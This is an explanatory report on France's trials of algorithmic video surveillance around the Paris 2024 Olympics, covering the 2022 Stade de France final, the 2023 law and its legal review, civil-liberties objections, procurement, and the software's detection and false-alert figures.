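# Saint-Denis and the trials of algorithmic video surveillance around the Paris 2024 Olympics

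## Saint-Denis, the 2022 final and the case for automated cameras

Algorithmic video surveillance (VSA) is software that analyses camera images in real time and alerts an operator when it detects an event its users chose in advance. France authorised a national experiment with VSA in its law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics, and the Stade de France, in the northern suburb of Saint-Denis, became one of the few places where police tried the software repeatedly. An incident at the same stadium had prompted the experiment. On 28 May 2022, before the Champions League final between Liverpool and Real Madrid, a crowd got stuck on its way to the gates, police used tear gas near the fences, and thieves robbed supporters on the forecourt. Two official inquiries then recommended many measures, including software to count people and detect crowd movements. The experiment was due to end in March 2025,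 but a 2026 law extends it to 2030.

### A stadium town and its cameras

Saint-Denis has about 149,000 inhabitants, more than any other suburb of Paris. It lies in the department of Seine-Saint-Denis and belongs to Plaine Commune, a group of neighbouring towns that the mayor of Saint-Denis, Mathieu Hanotin, also chaired in 2022. The Stade de France was built in Saint-Denis in the 1990s. The athletes' village for the 2024 Games was built nearby, across Saint-Denis, Saint-Ouen and L'Île-Saint-Denis, in a mostly working-class area.

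*Les grands événements, olympiades de la sécurité urbaine numérique ?* (2021), by the researcher Myrtille Picaud, describes events of this size as catalysts for security technology. They give the security industry a showcase, and a 2020 contract between the French state and that industry listed major events and the Olympics first among its projects. They also give engineers a full-scale test, since software that works on good images in a laboratory may do worse on a badly lit street camera. And they give officials a reason to change the law. According to Picaud's notes from a meeting in February 2019, a senior official from the prime minister's security secretariat said they had eighteen months to find a legislative route for testing tools such as facial recognition in real conditions. Her evidence covers what officials and companies wanted before the Games, not how the equipment later performed,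 but it shows that officials had this aim three years before the final. She also asked what would happen to sensors in working-class districts afterwards, since governments have often made temporary security measures permanent.

The town had been expanding its ordinary video surveillance in the meantime. A government reply published by the Assemblée nationale during the 2007–2012 legislature cited a study in favour of about thirty cameras there. Hanotin told senators that by June 2022 Saint-Denis had gone from 60 cameras to more than 220 in two years, with state support, and had a control room where staff watched the images live. *93 caméras à Saint-Denis et inauguration du nouveau centre de supervision urbain* (thomas_stdenis, 2021), a post on an activist forum, relayed local press coverage of the control room's opening in May 2021. According to that coverage, the town wanted 400 cameras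 by the Games, and Hanotin hoped to add artificial intelligence, for instance to issue fines automatically for fly-tipping. Next door, the Ville d'Aubervilliers sought a grant for 26 cameras, partly to manage crowds on routes people would take during the Games.

Despite Hanotin's hope, Saint-Denis did not run its own VSA trial under the 2023 law. Cannes was the only town to take part, according to *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), the report of the official evaluation committee led by Christian Vigouroux. The police prefecture, the state police authority for Paris and its inner suburbs, ran the software at the Stade de France.

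### The final of 28 May 2022

The fullest reconstruction of the evening is the Senate inquiry by Buffet and Lafon (2022), *Les incidents survenus au Stade de France le 28 mai 2022*. The senators traced the first difficulty to a strike on the RER B, one of two suburban railway lines that serve the stadium. Transport operators steered passengers to the other line, the RER D. About 6,200 people came by the RER B, a third of the usual number, and some 37,000 by the RER D, roughly three times as many as usual.

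The path from the RER D station led into a checkpoint that combined an anti-terrorist search with a ticket check. Vehicles parked there to stop ramming attacks narrowed the passage to four or five metres. People whose tickets failed could not turn back against the crowd behind them. The plans included an alternative route towards the wider avenue by the RER B station, but five days before the final the police prefecture had asked for its signs to be removed. The prefect estimated that 10,000 to 15,000 people were in the bottleneck.

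At 19:39 he lifted the checkpoint to avoid a crush. That let 300 to 400 people he called "undesirables" onto the forecourt, and police used tear gas to push the crowd back from the stadium fence. At 21:00, the planned kick-off time, about 15,000 spectators were still not in the stands. The match began at 21:36.

The interior minister at first blamed Liverpool supporters. Forged tickets did play a part. The French football federation counted 2,471 of them at the scanners, ten times the usual figure. But the senators denied that forged tickets were the main cause and called the accusation against the supporters unjust. France's Defender of Rights, an independent institution, later cleared the supporters too, according to The Irish News' *New report condemns use of tear gas against fans*. *The crowd management failure at 2022 champions league final* (Lestrelin, 2025) also treats the evening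 as a failure of organisation.

Michel Cadot, the government's delegate for major sporting events, reported to the prime minister on 10 June. He found that a chain of "failures" had done "severe damage" to the country's image but did not single out the police, as AFP reported in *Champions League chaos caused severe damage to France's image* (2022). He also recommended a legal framework for running algorithms on some video streams at competition sites and in the surrounding streets, to count people, follow flows, and detect abnormal situations, gatherings and crowd movements. The Senate committees, which reported in July, asked for a narrower, experimental legal basis for counting people and detecting crowd movements. This was the eleventh of their fifteen recommendations, and most of the others concerned more ordinary matters such as tickets, walking routes, stewards and the use of tear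 gas.

The inquiry's timeline gives reason to doubt how much such software would have helped. From 18:05 SNCF, the national railway company, sent passenger counts to the stadium's command post every half hour, and the imbalance between the two lines was clear from the start. According to the interior minister, the officer in charge of the checkpoint decided on a detour at 18:50. The prefect put the diversion towards the RER B route at 19:18 and conceded that it could have come a quarter of an hour sooner. Buffet and Lafon thought that even this would probably have been too late. Staff in the command post also saw pickpockets on their screens, but the officers on the ground, most of them assigned to counter-terrorism, did not intervene.

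A half-hourly count at a station exit does not measure how tightly people are standing in a passage further on. A camera above the checkpoint, set to send an alert at a given density, might have detected the build-up earlier and made it harder to overlook. Even so, somebody would have needed the authority to act on the alert and a signposted route to send people down. That evening there was no such route and the authority came slowly, so the final makes a better case for crowd planning than for VSA.

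The proposal for automated cameras predated the 2022 final. Officials preparing the Games had discussed such tools with the president of the CNIL, France's independent data protection authority, between late 2020 and summer 2021. The deputy Jean-Michel Mis took up their proposal in a report in September 2021. In October, the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser and France's highest administrative court, examined a draft provision meant for a law on criminal responsibility and internal security. The disorder in Saint-Denis gave this earlier effort to legislate new urgency.

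### From camera to alert

A video surveillance system consists of cameras, servers that store the images and run the management software, and screens for the operators. VSA adds a program that analyses the video streams, either on the servers or in the cameras. The appeal is clear at SNCF, which has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains and a few dozen people to watch them.

The supplier trains the program before delivery by showing it a very large number of short video clips, each labelled to indicate whether the event occurs in it. To teach it to detect a fall, engineers use many clips of people falling. In the French trials, the program did not continue learning from the cameras that operators connected it to, a restriction that the Comité d'évaluation attributed to political, administrative and technical choices.

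Users can still adjust the calibration. Once a camera is in position, technicians draw a polygon on its image around the zone to watch, choose the event to detect there and set the threshold that triggers an alert, such as a number of people per square metre. SNCF at first allowed nearly two weeks for this before an event, whereas the police prefecture's first calibration sessions, at concerts and trade fairs, lasted less than three days. Calibration also requires a fixed view. If an operator turns the camera, the polygon may fall outside the picture or cover an area that nobody meant to watch, so SNCF excluded cameras with optical zoom.

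In a hypothetical example, technicians draw a polygon around the floor of a station hall, select "abandoned object" and set a delay of 45 seconds. A traveller then puts down a suitcase and walks to a ticket machine just outside the frame.

1. The camera sends its images to the server, where the program detects a stationary object with nobody beside it.
2. After 45 seconds the program sends an alert that contains the camera's identity, the time and the type of event. It does not outline the case on the screen.
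3. The operator opens the stream, works out what set off the alert, and checks other cameras nearby, which need not run VSA at all.
4. One of them shows the owner at the ticket machine. The operator dismisses the alert, and after a minute the traveller comes back for the case.

The program did what its settings required, but nobody had abandoned anything. Whether this alert counts as correct or false depends partly on the definition, which makes accuracy figures for this kind of event hard to interpret. A five-minute delay would have spared the operator the interruption, but an alert for a bag that really had been abandoned would also take five minutes. The program could not search for the owner because the French rules allowed it only to detect the object.

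The human check is both a legal and a practical requirement. According to the CNIL's guidance on "augmented" cameras, its name for this equipment, authorised staff confirm or reject each alert and decide whether to call anyone. France's national human rights commission doubted in June 2024 that this would be enough, because people tend to follow what a machine recommends. The operator in the suitcase example has a second camera and a calm minute to look, but an operator in a busy control room may have neither.

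### Faces and recordings

The VSA programs in the French trials signalled events and did not identify or categorise individuals. Facial recognition measures a face and compares it with stored data to establish who a person is, and the 2023 law prohibits it outright. The CNIL regards facial recognition as a separate danger because a face is permanent data, its recognition could end anonymity in public places, and error rates can vary with sex or skin colour. However, some of the systems that French authorities had acquired before 2023 appeared to include facial recognition functions, which was a large part of why they caused alarm.

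VSA analyses live images to prevent harm, but police also use software to search recordings after the event. Article 230-20 of the code of criminal procedure lets investigators do this under judicial authority, for purposes that the code specifies. The Israeli company Briefcam sells this kind of software. In a parliamentary question, the deputy Jérôme Guedj (2023) cited a report by the investigative outlet Disclose that more than 200 municipal police forces had used Briefcam's software since 2015 without informing residents. In December 2024 the CNIL gave the interior ministry and six towns formal notice to correct breaches in their use of it.

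### Trials without a law

Live analysis was also on the market well before parliament dealt with it. Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes had launched "safe city" projects, which *Peur sur la ville* (Picaud, 2021) describes as the security counterpart of the "smart city". SNCF and RATP, the Paris region's metro and transport operator, had their own programmes, mainly to detect abandoned objects. In 2019 the CNIL gave a favourable opinion on an SNCF trial of software that tracked people without using biometric data.

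The two companies also joined Prevent, a European project with a budget of €13.3 million, 90% of it from the European Commission. Prevent's software was to link an abandoned object to its owner through features such as clothing colour or general body shape, and then locate that person. SNCF and RATP later cancelled the operational tests they had planned for 2024 because the 2023 law did not provide for such a search and restricted trials to products the state had selected.

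In a March 2022 report, the Conseil d'État wrote that the most intrusive systems, including automated analysis of images from public space, might need parliament's express consent and specific safeguards. The CNIL published a firmer position that July. It held that police use of "augmented" cameras could affect the basic guarantees citizens have in exercising their freedoms, which the French constitution reserves for statute. Even for temporary use at particular events, neither the general data protection act nor a government decree was a sufficient legal basis, let alone a mayor's decision.

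The CNIL reasoned that Parliament had written the existing rules for cameras that record and people who watch, and that an algorithm that picks out "suspect" behaviour changes both the degree and the nature of remote surveillance in the street. It also objected that the tools were spreading town by town without anyone assessing the overall need for them. It did not declare them unacceptable in principle, but left it to lawmakers to "possibly" authorise them through a specific law after democratic debate.

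The CNIL's position was a regulator's opinion and did not bind the courts, which mostly avoided the question. When La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, challenged Marseille's contract for "intelligent" cameras, the city's administrative court rejected the case in June 2023 without deciding whether such a system was lawful. An appeal court annulled the judgment in October 2024, but it did not rule on lawfulness either. By then the government had taken the route the CNIL had pointed to, and parliament had passed the 2023 Olympics law ten months after the CNIL published its position.

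## The 2023 law, its safeguards and its opponents

Parliament adopted the Olympics law on 12 April 2023. Three weeks earlier, deputies had tried to remove its article on VSA. The official record of the debate, the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 22 mars 2023* (2023), lists twelve amendments to delete it. Sandra Regol, a Green deputy, spoke first for deletion and later sat on the official evaluation committee. The article stayed in the law as article 10, and its opponents took it to the constitutional court.

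### What article 10 permits

Article 10, as printed in the Journal officiel (2023), allows VSA only to ensure the safety of sporting, recreational or cultural events whose size or circumstances create a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. That covers concerts and Christmas markets as well as the Games, but not everyday policing of a shopping street. The cameras may be at or around the venue, in public transport vehicles and stations, and on the routes that lead there.

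The software may work only in real time, so investigators cannot use it to search recordings for a culprit. It may not use facial recognition, biometric identification or any biometric data, and it may not link automatically to other files of personal data. Its only output is an alert that names the event. An alert cannot by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual, and the people who run the software must keep control of it at all times.

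Each use needs authorisation from the prefect, who represents the state in the department, or from the prefect of police in Paris. The prefect must find the use proportionate and publish a reasoned decision that names the event, the area and the services involved. An authorisation lasts a month at most, and the prefect can renew it if the grounds still apply. The public must receive notice beforehand, unless circumstances prevent it or notice would defeat the purpose. The trials were originally due to end on 31 March 2025.

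A government decree of 28 August 2023 lists the eight predetermined events that the software may detect:

- abandoned objects;
- the presence or use of weapons;
- a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of traffic;
- a person or vehicle entering or standing in a prohibited or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- a crowd movement;
- too high a density of people;
- the start of a fire.

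According to the Comité d'évaluation, the list came from a national risk analysis by the Olympic intelligence centre and 25 public and private bodies. The risks they considered most critical included lone attackers with firearms, unattended objects that require bomb disposal teams and delay spectators, fraudulent entry, and crowds so dense that an incident could set them moving.

The users took the limit on what VSA could be used for seriously, at least in the cases the Comité d'évaluation describes. During the Games, the police prefecture considered using VSA at Versailles to find out who was damaging optical cables, but doubted that the law allowed it. Staff watched the footage themselves and found that a marten was responsible. RATP declined to test crowd detection with its own employees in a closed station because it was unsure that this was lawful, so the safeguard also made it harder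 to find out whether the software worked.

The boundary is less clear when one alert serves two purposes. If a camera watches a depot entrance for personal safety and the intruder turns out to be a graffiti writer, staff may intervene, but they may not put the software on that camera in order to catch graffiti writers.

### Review by the CNIL and the constitutional court

The CNIL called for a specific law in July 2022 and followed this one from the bill to the trials. In its opinion on the bill, it warned of mass collection of personal data and automated surveillance in real time. It called even an experimental deployment a "turning point" that would help define the general role of such technology. The exclusion of facial recognition was one of its requests. Article 10 required the government to obtain the CNIL's opinion before issuing the decree that authorised the software.

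The regulator, the CNIL, also advised about ten companies competing for the state contract and gave them its first legal and technical comments in July 2023. Its staff helped set the criteria for the laboratory tests and attended the police prefecture's first trial in real conditions, at a Depeche Mode concert in March 2024. Once the trials were under way, prefects sent the CNIL their authorisations, and each user sent it a commitment to comply with the rules and an updated assessment of the risks to personal data. It also received a report every three months.

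This gave the CNIL a good view of the experiment, but its oversight had two weaknesses. First, Article 10 required it both to advise the suppliers and to inspect the result. Second, the calibration phase needed no authorisation from a prefect. Users often wrote a risk assessment for that phase too, but the decree did not require them to send it to the CNIL, and they did not send it.

Outside the experiment, the CNIL remained as strict as before. In *Caméras augmentées sur la voie publique* (2024), for example, the CNIL states that a local authority may not run software on its street cameras to detect fly-tipping unless a legal text allows this. That rules out the use the mayor of Saint-Denis had hoped for in 2021.

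More than sixty left-wing deputies, including Regol, referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews whether laws comply with the French constitution. They objected that the trial would outlast the Games by six months and that parliament had left essential choices, including which events the software would detect, to a decree. They also argued that the software might discriminate, and that detecting some of these events would necessarily involve biometric data.

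The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld article 10 with one reservation. The Conseil accepted that VSA does not change how cameras collect images, but held that special safeguards are needed to protect the right to privacy because systematic automated analysis can extract far more details from those images, and more precise ones. It found enough safeguards in the text, which excludes events where only property is at risk, lets a judge urgently suspend a prefect's decision, and keeps humans in control throughout.

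Under article 10, a prefect "may" suspend or end an authorisation when its grounds no longer exist. In its reservation, the Conseil constitutionnel ruled that this respects privacy only if the prefect must then end the authorisation immediately.

The judges answered objections to the trial's length by saying that parliament had not meant it for the Games alone and had set a definite end. The French constitution allows experimental laws with a limited purpose and duration. Renaissance Numérique (2023), a think tank on digital policy, had called this one a "pseudo-experiment". The court treated it as a real experiment, so parliament would have to consider how well VSA had prevented threats to public order before making it permanent. The court could then examine its constitutionality again.

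In practice, the prefect's authorisation protected people less than the judges' reasoning suggests. The prefect of police also heads one of the services that used the software, so he was authorising his own staff to use it. People can challenge an authorisation in court only if they learn of it in time. He signed the order for the start of the Games on 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony, and the prefecture published it five days later, when the software was already in use. The prefecture blamed an internal failure at a very busy time. The Comité d'évaluation found that the delay had impaired the right of appeal. The Defender of Rights, who had pointed out the delay, proposed publishing such orders 48 hours before each event.

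### La Quadrature du Net's case for a ban

La Quadrature du Net had given members of parliament a briefing against the bill in January 2023. The briefing, *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), argues that using software to analyse bodies and behaviour in public means processing biometric data, that nobody has shown the software is necessary, and that only a ban protects people. After the vote, La Quadrature du Net (2023) and four other associations sent the constitutional court a submission against article 10.

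Whether VSA processes biometric data depends on the definition in the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Data are biometric if they result from specific technical processing, relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. La Quadrature reads this definition broadly. The classification matters because the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data with only a few exceptions, and article 10 of the 2023 law prohibits it altogether.

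VSA comes close to meeting the first two conditions whenever the event to be detected involves a person. To detect a fall, a program has to pick out a body and register that it is lying on the ground. The streams that SNCF's servers analysed contained outlines of people, which the system deleted immediately. The disagreement is therefore about unique identification.

The Conseil d'État noted in its opinion on the bill that the software would neither collect nor use biometric data. The constitutional court relied on the same prohibition and told the government to choose events that software could detect without such data. Both bodies described what the text forbids, months before the state had selected a product, so their conclusions do not establish what a given program does.

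The Comité d'évaluation saw the software at work and reported that the detection algorithm used no biometric data, nor even identifying details such as the colour of someone's clothes. It then asked whether spotting a silhouette might still count as using biometric data, since operators can afterwards find the same person on other cameras. It acknowledged that the point was contested and concluded, for the time being, that the practice was lawful.

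The committee has the stronger position on the wording of the GDPR. A program that estimates density does not need to tell one person from another. An intrusion alert is a harder case because it directs an operator to one particular person, whom the operator can then follow on the ordinary cameras. Even then, the operator recognises the person, not the program. La Quadrature's description would fit a program like Prevent's much better, since it was meant to search for the owner of a bag.

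People filmed by the cameras have data rights, because images of them are personal data even if a system deletes them within moments. But the decree removed the right to object, and the right of access proved awkward to use. SNCF received eleven access requests and granted three, for which it had to anonymise other passengers in 24 video sequences. Most of the rest failed because the station was not part of the trial or because staff could not identify the person from the details supplied.

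La Quadrature argued that the government could not demonstrate "absolute necessity", the test that French law applies when police process biometric data. It said that no public scientific evidence existed on how well VSA worked, that France had never properly evaluated ordinary video surveillance either, and that the few existing studies had found ordinary video surveillance useless.

The government justified the trial by pointing to the scale of the Games, with more than 13 million expected spectators, about fifty sites and a need for 22,000 private security guards a day. Officials hoped that the software would help them deploy police more efficiently. They also had an economic aim, which was to encourage the French security industry. The Conseil d'État thought the trial was likely to make policing such large events more effective.

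These are reasons to try the software, not evidence that anyone needed it, and on the evidence available in early 2023 La Quadrature was right. But its demand for proof also supports holding a trial, since a trial is one of the few ways to get that proof. The strength of this argument depends on whether the authorities set up a trial whose results could have gone against them.

La Quadrature's case for a ban starts with the software's versatility. It contends that the settings that pick out a "suspicious event" live are strictly similar to those that pick out a suspect in recordings, so a law that permits one use at a time leaves the means for the others in place. It also objects to the power of the people who choose and label the training clips, since they decide what the program will treat as abnormal. It cites COMPAS, American software that estimates the risk of reoffending, which La Quadrature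 says had learned from racist police decisions.

The Conseil d'État replied that a trial limited in time and space raised no objection under the constitution or France's treaties. The Comité d'évaluation found no use that was discriminatory or outside the legal limits. Operators had chosen stations for their events or many connecting lines, not for who travels through them. The Defender of Rights had several criticisms of the experiment but agreed that a short list of events reduces the risk of discrimination. France's national human rights commission also accepted an exception to the ban on biometric identification for serious and imminent threats to life.

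The committee's own findings also partly support La Quadrature. In stations, the software could mistake people sitting beside their luggage for objects, an error that someone might misuse to single out homeless people. Outside the experiment, some local authorities were apparently still using unlawful systems. The department of Loire-Atlantique had installed one on the Saint-Nazaire bridge in June 2023 and was contesting the prefecture's opposition in court. This is a reason not to rely on legal limits alone, but it is almost as strong a reason to doubt a ban, which would need the same enforcement.

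### Human control and automation bias

Nearly every defence of article 10 relies on the person who checks the alert. In June 2024 the national human rights commission raised concerns about automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. It warned that the operator would carry out the machine's suggestions more than check them, and asked the authorities to find ways to guarantee the operator's autonomy.

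Some features of the trials worked against this bias. Alerts did not mark what had triggered them, so operators had to look for the reason. Staff had to be trained in data protection and in the software before they could receive alerts, and users had to keep a register of what followed each alert. The police prefecture drew its statistics for the Paralympics, including those on false alerts, from these registers, so operators evidently did reject some alerts.

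This is only partly reassuring, because an operator who sees nothing wrong still has to decide whether the program made a mistake or detected something he missed. The problem may grow as the software improves, since staff who seldom see false alerts have less reason to check the next one carefully. Counts of false alerts and interventions cannot show how often an operator confirmed something he would have ignored without the prompt. The Comité d'évaluation raised the possibility of compulsory training on handling alerts and of having more than one person decide on doubtful ones.

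French case law on parking shows what a stronger guarantee might look like. Some towns use geolocation to issue parking charges, and in November 2024 the Conseil d'État ruled that if a driver gives reasons for disputing the recorded location, the authority must check the photographs and side with the driver unless they confirm the location. By contrast, a person whom police approach after a VSA alert has no charge to contest and may never learn that there was an alert.

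The quality of human review also matters under the EU's AI Act, which imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. The Comité d'évaluation thought that VSA probably fell outside this category, under an exception for software that improves the result of a human activity already carried out. The exception fits VSA poorly, because the alert comes before the operator has assessed anything. Classifying VSA as high-risk may change little in practice, though, because article 10 of the 2023 law already imposes most of the same duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

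### Five products and one main supplier

Under Article 10, only the state could develop or buy the software, so SNCF, RATP and the towns could not choose their own. The interior ministry opened a single national tender in August 2023 and announced the winners in December. Time was short, and the ministry bought existing products instead of developing one.

At this stage, the ministry narrowed the experiment further by leaving out drones, because it judged the technology too immature, although the law allowed VSA on their images. It also excluded software that keeps learning while in use, which may have discouraged suppliers with more sophisticated products. Article 10 allowed the state to use a sample of real camera images as training data for up to twelve months. Yet the Comité d'évaluation states that nobody collected extra training data during the trials and that doing so fell outside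 the legal framework. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the text of the law.

The national metrology and testing laboratory tested five competing products in two rounds, using sets of images that the interior ministry had made for the purpose. The state cybersecurity agency then examined the products. Every product had to detect intrusions, crowd movements and abnormal density, while detecting abandoned objects, weapons, people on the ground and fires was optional. Technical quality made up 60% of the final score and price 40%. Test results for detection accounted for 36.67% of the technical mark, or about 22% of the total, so price counted for nearly twice as much as detection performance.

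The ministry divided the contract into four lots:

| Lot | First-ranked supplier | Tested in the trials? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris region | Wintics | Yes |
| Rhône-Alpes, Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, Corsica and overseas | Videtics | Only in Cannes |
| Other regions | Chapvision | No |
| Public transport | Wintics | Yes |

To try out several products, the ministry barred any company from ranking first in more than one of the three regional lots. The rule had little effect because every trial except those in Cannes took place in the Paris region, where Wintics ranked first. Lower-ranked suppliers could take a job only if Wintics declined it, which never happened. The police prefecture, SNCF and RATP therefore all used Wintics's software, including at the Stade de France.

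By early January 2025 the state had committed about €886,000 under the contract: some €385,000 for RATP, €238,000 for SNCF, €222,000 for the police prefecture and €41,000 for Cannes. The transport operators and Cannes had to reimburse the ministry in full. The Comité d'évaluation regretted that the rules had left most users with only one product to test.

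## What was deployed in 2024 and what it detected

The police prefecture first tried Wintics's software in real conditions on 3 March 2024, at a Depeche Mode concert at the Bercy arena in Paris. This was a calibration test, so technicians adjusted the cameras and nobody acted on the alerts. Laurent Nuñez, the prefect of police, announced that "all the lights are green", as Jabkhiro and Pretot reported in *How France plans to use AI to keep Paris 2024 safe*. The test allowed him to vouch for the equipment, but gave him little basis for saying that it would be useful to officers.

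### Thirty-three events

Live use began on 19 April. RATP ran the software for a Black Eyed Peas concert at the La Défense arena, and SNCF ran it that weekend for a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Lyon. The police prefecture followed in May at the Roland-Garros tennis tournament, with a set-up that the Comité d'évaluation found very modest. By the end of December, the prefecture had run trials at 14 events, RATP at eight, SNCF at seven and Cannes at four, for a total of 33.

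At their widest, the trials covered about 70 places and 800 cameras. The camera total is the sum of each user's largest single deployment, with about 190 for the prefecture, 300 each for SNCF and RATP, and 17 for Cannes. More cameras than that ran the software at some point, as RATP alone used 830 during the Olympics, switching between groups of 250 to 300 every two or three days. A deputy put the number in use during the Olympic fortnight at 485, according to *Compte rendu n° 4* (2024), the Assemblée nationale's record of a hearing with Nuñez that September.

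The committee gives the number of police sites for the Olympics as both 12 and 13, and the number of RATP stations as both 46 and 48. The higher RATP figure may be the combined total for the Olympics and Paralympics.

About €886,000 was committed under the software contract, or roughly €27,000 per event, excluding the time of police and transport staff. Most of the places where the software was used were stations. The prefecture's Olympic sites usually had fewer than ten cameras, set to detect one to three types of event, and the prefecture had trained fewer than ten operators. It trained about twenty more for the Paralympics, and Nuñez told the deputies that the tools were much more operational then.

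The trials continued into 2025. Committee members visited RATP on 3 January and SNCF on 6 January, and about €37,000 of the contract's cost fell in the 2025 budget, mostly for RATP. Nuñez had said that the prefecture would keep using the software until the experiment ended in March, but the committee had to report before the last trials. Two senators reviewed the experiment in February, but their *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025) used the committee's totals, so neither report covers what the software detected in the final months.

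### The Stade de France and its stations

The Comité d'évaluation says that repeated trials at the Stade de France and in Cannes let the teams adapt their methods. At many other sites, the prefecture fixed mobile cameras to roofs or balconies and sent the images over 4G. The 4G network around the Stade de France was saturated, so technicians placed cameras at a distance from the areas they wanted to watch and connected them through "dark fibre", optical cable already installed but not used by the police's permanent camera network.

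This dealt with the problem that a poor 4G connection may carry too few images per second for the software to work properly. However, false alerts increased the further a camera stood from the scene, and the prefecture warned that a distant camera might miss a movement in a very dense crowd. The software also did better in corridors than in open spaces. These findings suggest that the area around a stadium is one of the harder places to use it. The prefecture's detection figures are totals for all its sites, so they cannot show how well the software worked in Saint-Denis.

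The prefecture also ran a trial in the park at La Courneuve, a neighbouring town. It did not tell the committee about this site in time, although members saw the Stade de France trial on 30 July.

SNCF chose not to use VSA in the stations near the stadium during the Olympics, because so many police and railway security staff were already there. It preferred stations such as Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines, where staff could not cover every area. It also left out stations where nobody could have reached an incident in time. This was a sensible way to allocate a limited number of licences, but it meant SNCF did not try the software on the way out of the RER D station, where the 2022 bottleneck began to form.

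### The order for France–Israel

France played Israel at the Stade de France on 14 November 2024. The prefecture's technical department had asked on 8 November for permission to use VSA, and Nuñez signed the order on the 13th. The Préfecture de Paris published it on the day of the match in its official bulletin, *Recueil des actes administratifs spécial n°75-2024-713* (2024).

The order covered the cameras at the entrances to the stadium site, which a separate order had authorised for this match and for France–Japan. It didn't include a map or say how many cameras there were. The prefecture could run Wintics's software, Cityvision, from 16:00 until 02:00 for a match that kicked off at 20:45. During the Games, it had switched the software on three hours before each event and off two hours afterwards.

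Nuñez authorised the detection of seven of the eight predetermined events. He left out weapons, which Wintics had decided not to offer because its software did not detect them well enough. The seven included people on the ground, although the prefecture had dropped that function after calibration because it produced many false alerts. They also included abandoned objects, although the prefecture considered detecting them of little use in the street. Such an order therefore shows what the police were allowed to detect, but they may have used fewer functions.

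Most of the reasoning concerned the terrorist threat. Nuñez cited the 2015 suicide bombings at the stadium, the rise in antisemitic acts since October 2023 and the national alert level, which was at its highest. These are good reasons to protect the match, but he said much less about how each type of alert would help, and concluded in a single sentence that the measure was suitable and proportionate.

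The public was to learn of the trial from the interior ministry's website and from posters around the cameras, with a QR code linking to details and data rights. The order was published on the day the software came on, which left opponents only hours to go to court first. That was still more notice than they had at the start of the Games in July, when the order was published late. Nuñez told the Assemblée nationale that the prefecture had not used the July order, but this is hard to reconcile with the committee's account of a police trial at the Yves-du-Manoir stadium on 29 July, before that order was published.

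### Detections by type of event

The Comité d'évaluation collected the following figures from the users. "Relevant" means operationally relevant: the alert was correct and also mattered to security staff.

| Event | User and period | Alerts | False | Share false | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 21% | 11 |
| Intrusion | SNCF, all live trials | 893 | 233 | 26% | Not stated |
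| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 78% | 2 |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 168 | 62% | 21 |
| Excessive density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 12% | 1 |
| Excessive density | Police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 10% | Not stated |
| Wrong direction | Police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% | Not stated |
| Crowd movement | Police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 0% | Not stated |
| Fire | Police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 43% | Not stated |

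RATP's 2,085 Olympic alerts consisted of 1,569 true positives (1,222 + 42 + 305) and 516 false positives (324 + 151 + 41), so about 75% were correct. Only 14 alerts, or one in 149, were operationally relevant.

Intrusion alerts were the most useful to the transport operators, who want to know when someone is on the tracks. Many of the errors came from perspective, because in a flat image the head and chest of a person standing on a platform can appear to be over the rails. The software also reacted to passengers getting on and off trains and, at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue east of Paris, to branches, animals and insects. Correct alerts could be useless too, since a maintenance worker on the tracks counts as an intrusion unless staff have adjusted the settings.

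Abandoned objects were much harder to detect. The software had to find an object and determine that nobody was with it, without being able to recognise the owner. It could overlook an owner who was sitting down or wearing the same colour as the wall, and it could miss an abandoned bag because a stranger had stopped beside it. It usually classified luggage correctly when the surrounding area was empty, which is rare in a busy station.

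Of SNCF's 168 false alerts for abandoned objects, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from things like puddles, reflections and light. Technicians had calibrated the cameras in good weather, but the Games opened in heavy rain. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 concerned cleaning equipment. That left 21 worth checking, about one in 13 of all the alerts. Yet transport operators particularly want this function, because abandoned objects force SNCF to set up a security cordon about 14,000 times a year.

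The figures for density, the event closest to what went wrong in 2022, look much better. But the software sometimes had trouble counting tightly packed people, which is when an accurate count matters most. None of the density alerts led the transport operators to send a team, and the committee acknowledged that the trials had not really tested this use.

There were too few crowd movement alerts to judge how well the software detected such movements. SNCF reported only two and included neither in its Olympic count. RATP recorded one at a Taylor Swift concert before the Olympics and none during them. The software could also mistake people walking calmly in the same direction for a crowd movement.

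Only the prefecture and Cannes tried detecting fires and falls, and both functions failed. The programs mistook car headlights, illuminated signs and sunlit fountains for fires. In the prefecture's calibration tests, the software confused a person on the ground with any object of similar size. In Cannes, the other supplier's program mistook the pavement for a fallen person. Wintics said its fall detection was known to be weak when the state awarded the contract.

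Two of the users' totals need correcting or qualifying. SNCF recorded 989 alerts during the Olympics and said more than 80% were correct. But it counted only 660 correct intrusion alerts in all its live trials. Even if all 660 came during the Olympics, adding the 102 correct object alerts and five density alerts gives 767, or 78%. The prefecture's Paralympic figures add up to 431 alerts, of which 45 were false and 90% correct, and it said 55 had led the command room to take action. However, these figures include no intrusions, although committee members saw intrusion alerts at Vaires-sur-Marne during the Paralympics. The prefecture compiled no statistics for the Olympics because, it said, officers were not yet used to the software.

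### Missed events and high thresholds

The percentages above measure precision, the share of alerts that are correct:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

They do not measure recall, the share of real events that the software detects:

recall = true positives / (true positives + missed events)

To calculate recall, someone has to watch the same footage without the software and note what the software missed. Users rarely did this, mostly because they lacked time and staff. The committee had repeatedly asked them to check samples. It also wanted staff to leave bags or enter forbidden areas on purpose to see whether the software raised an alert.

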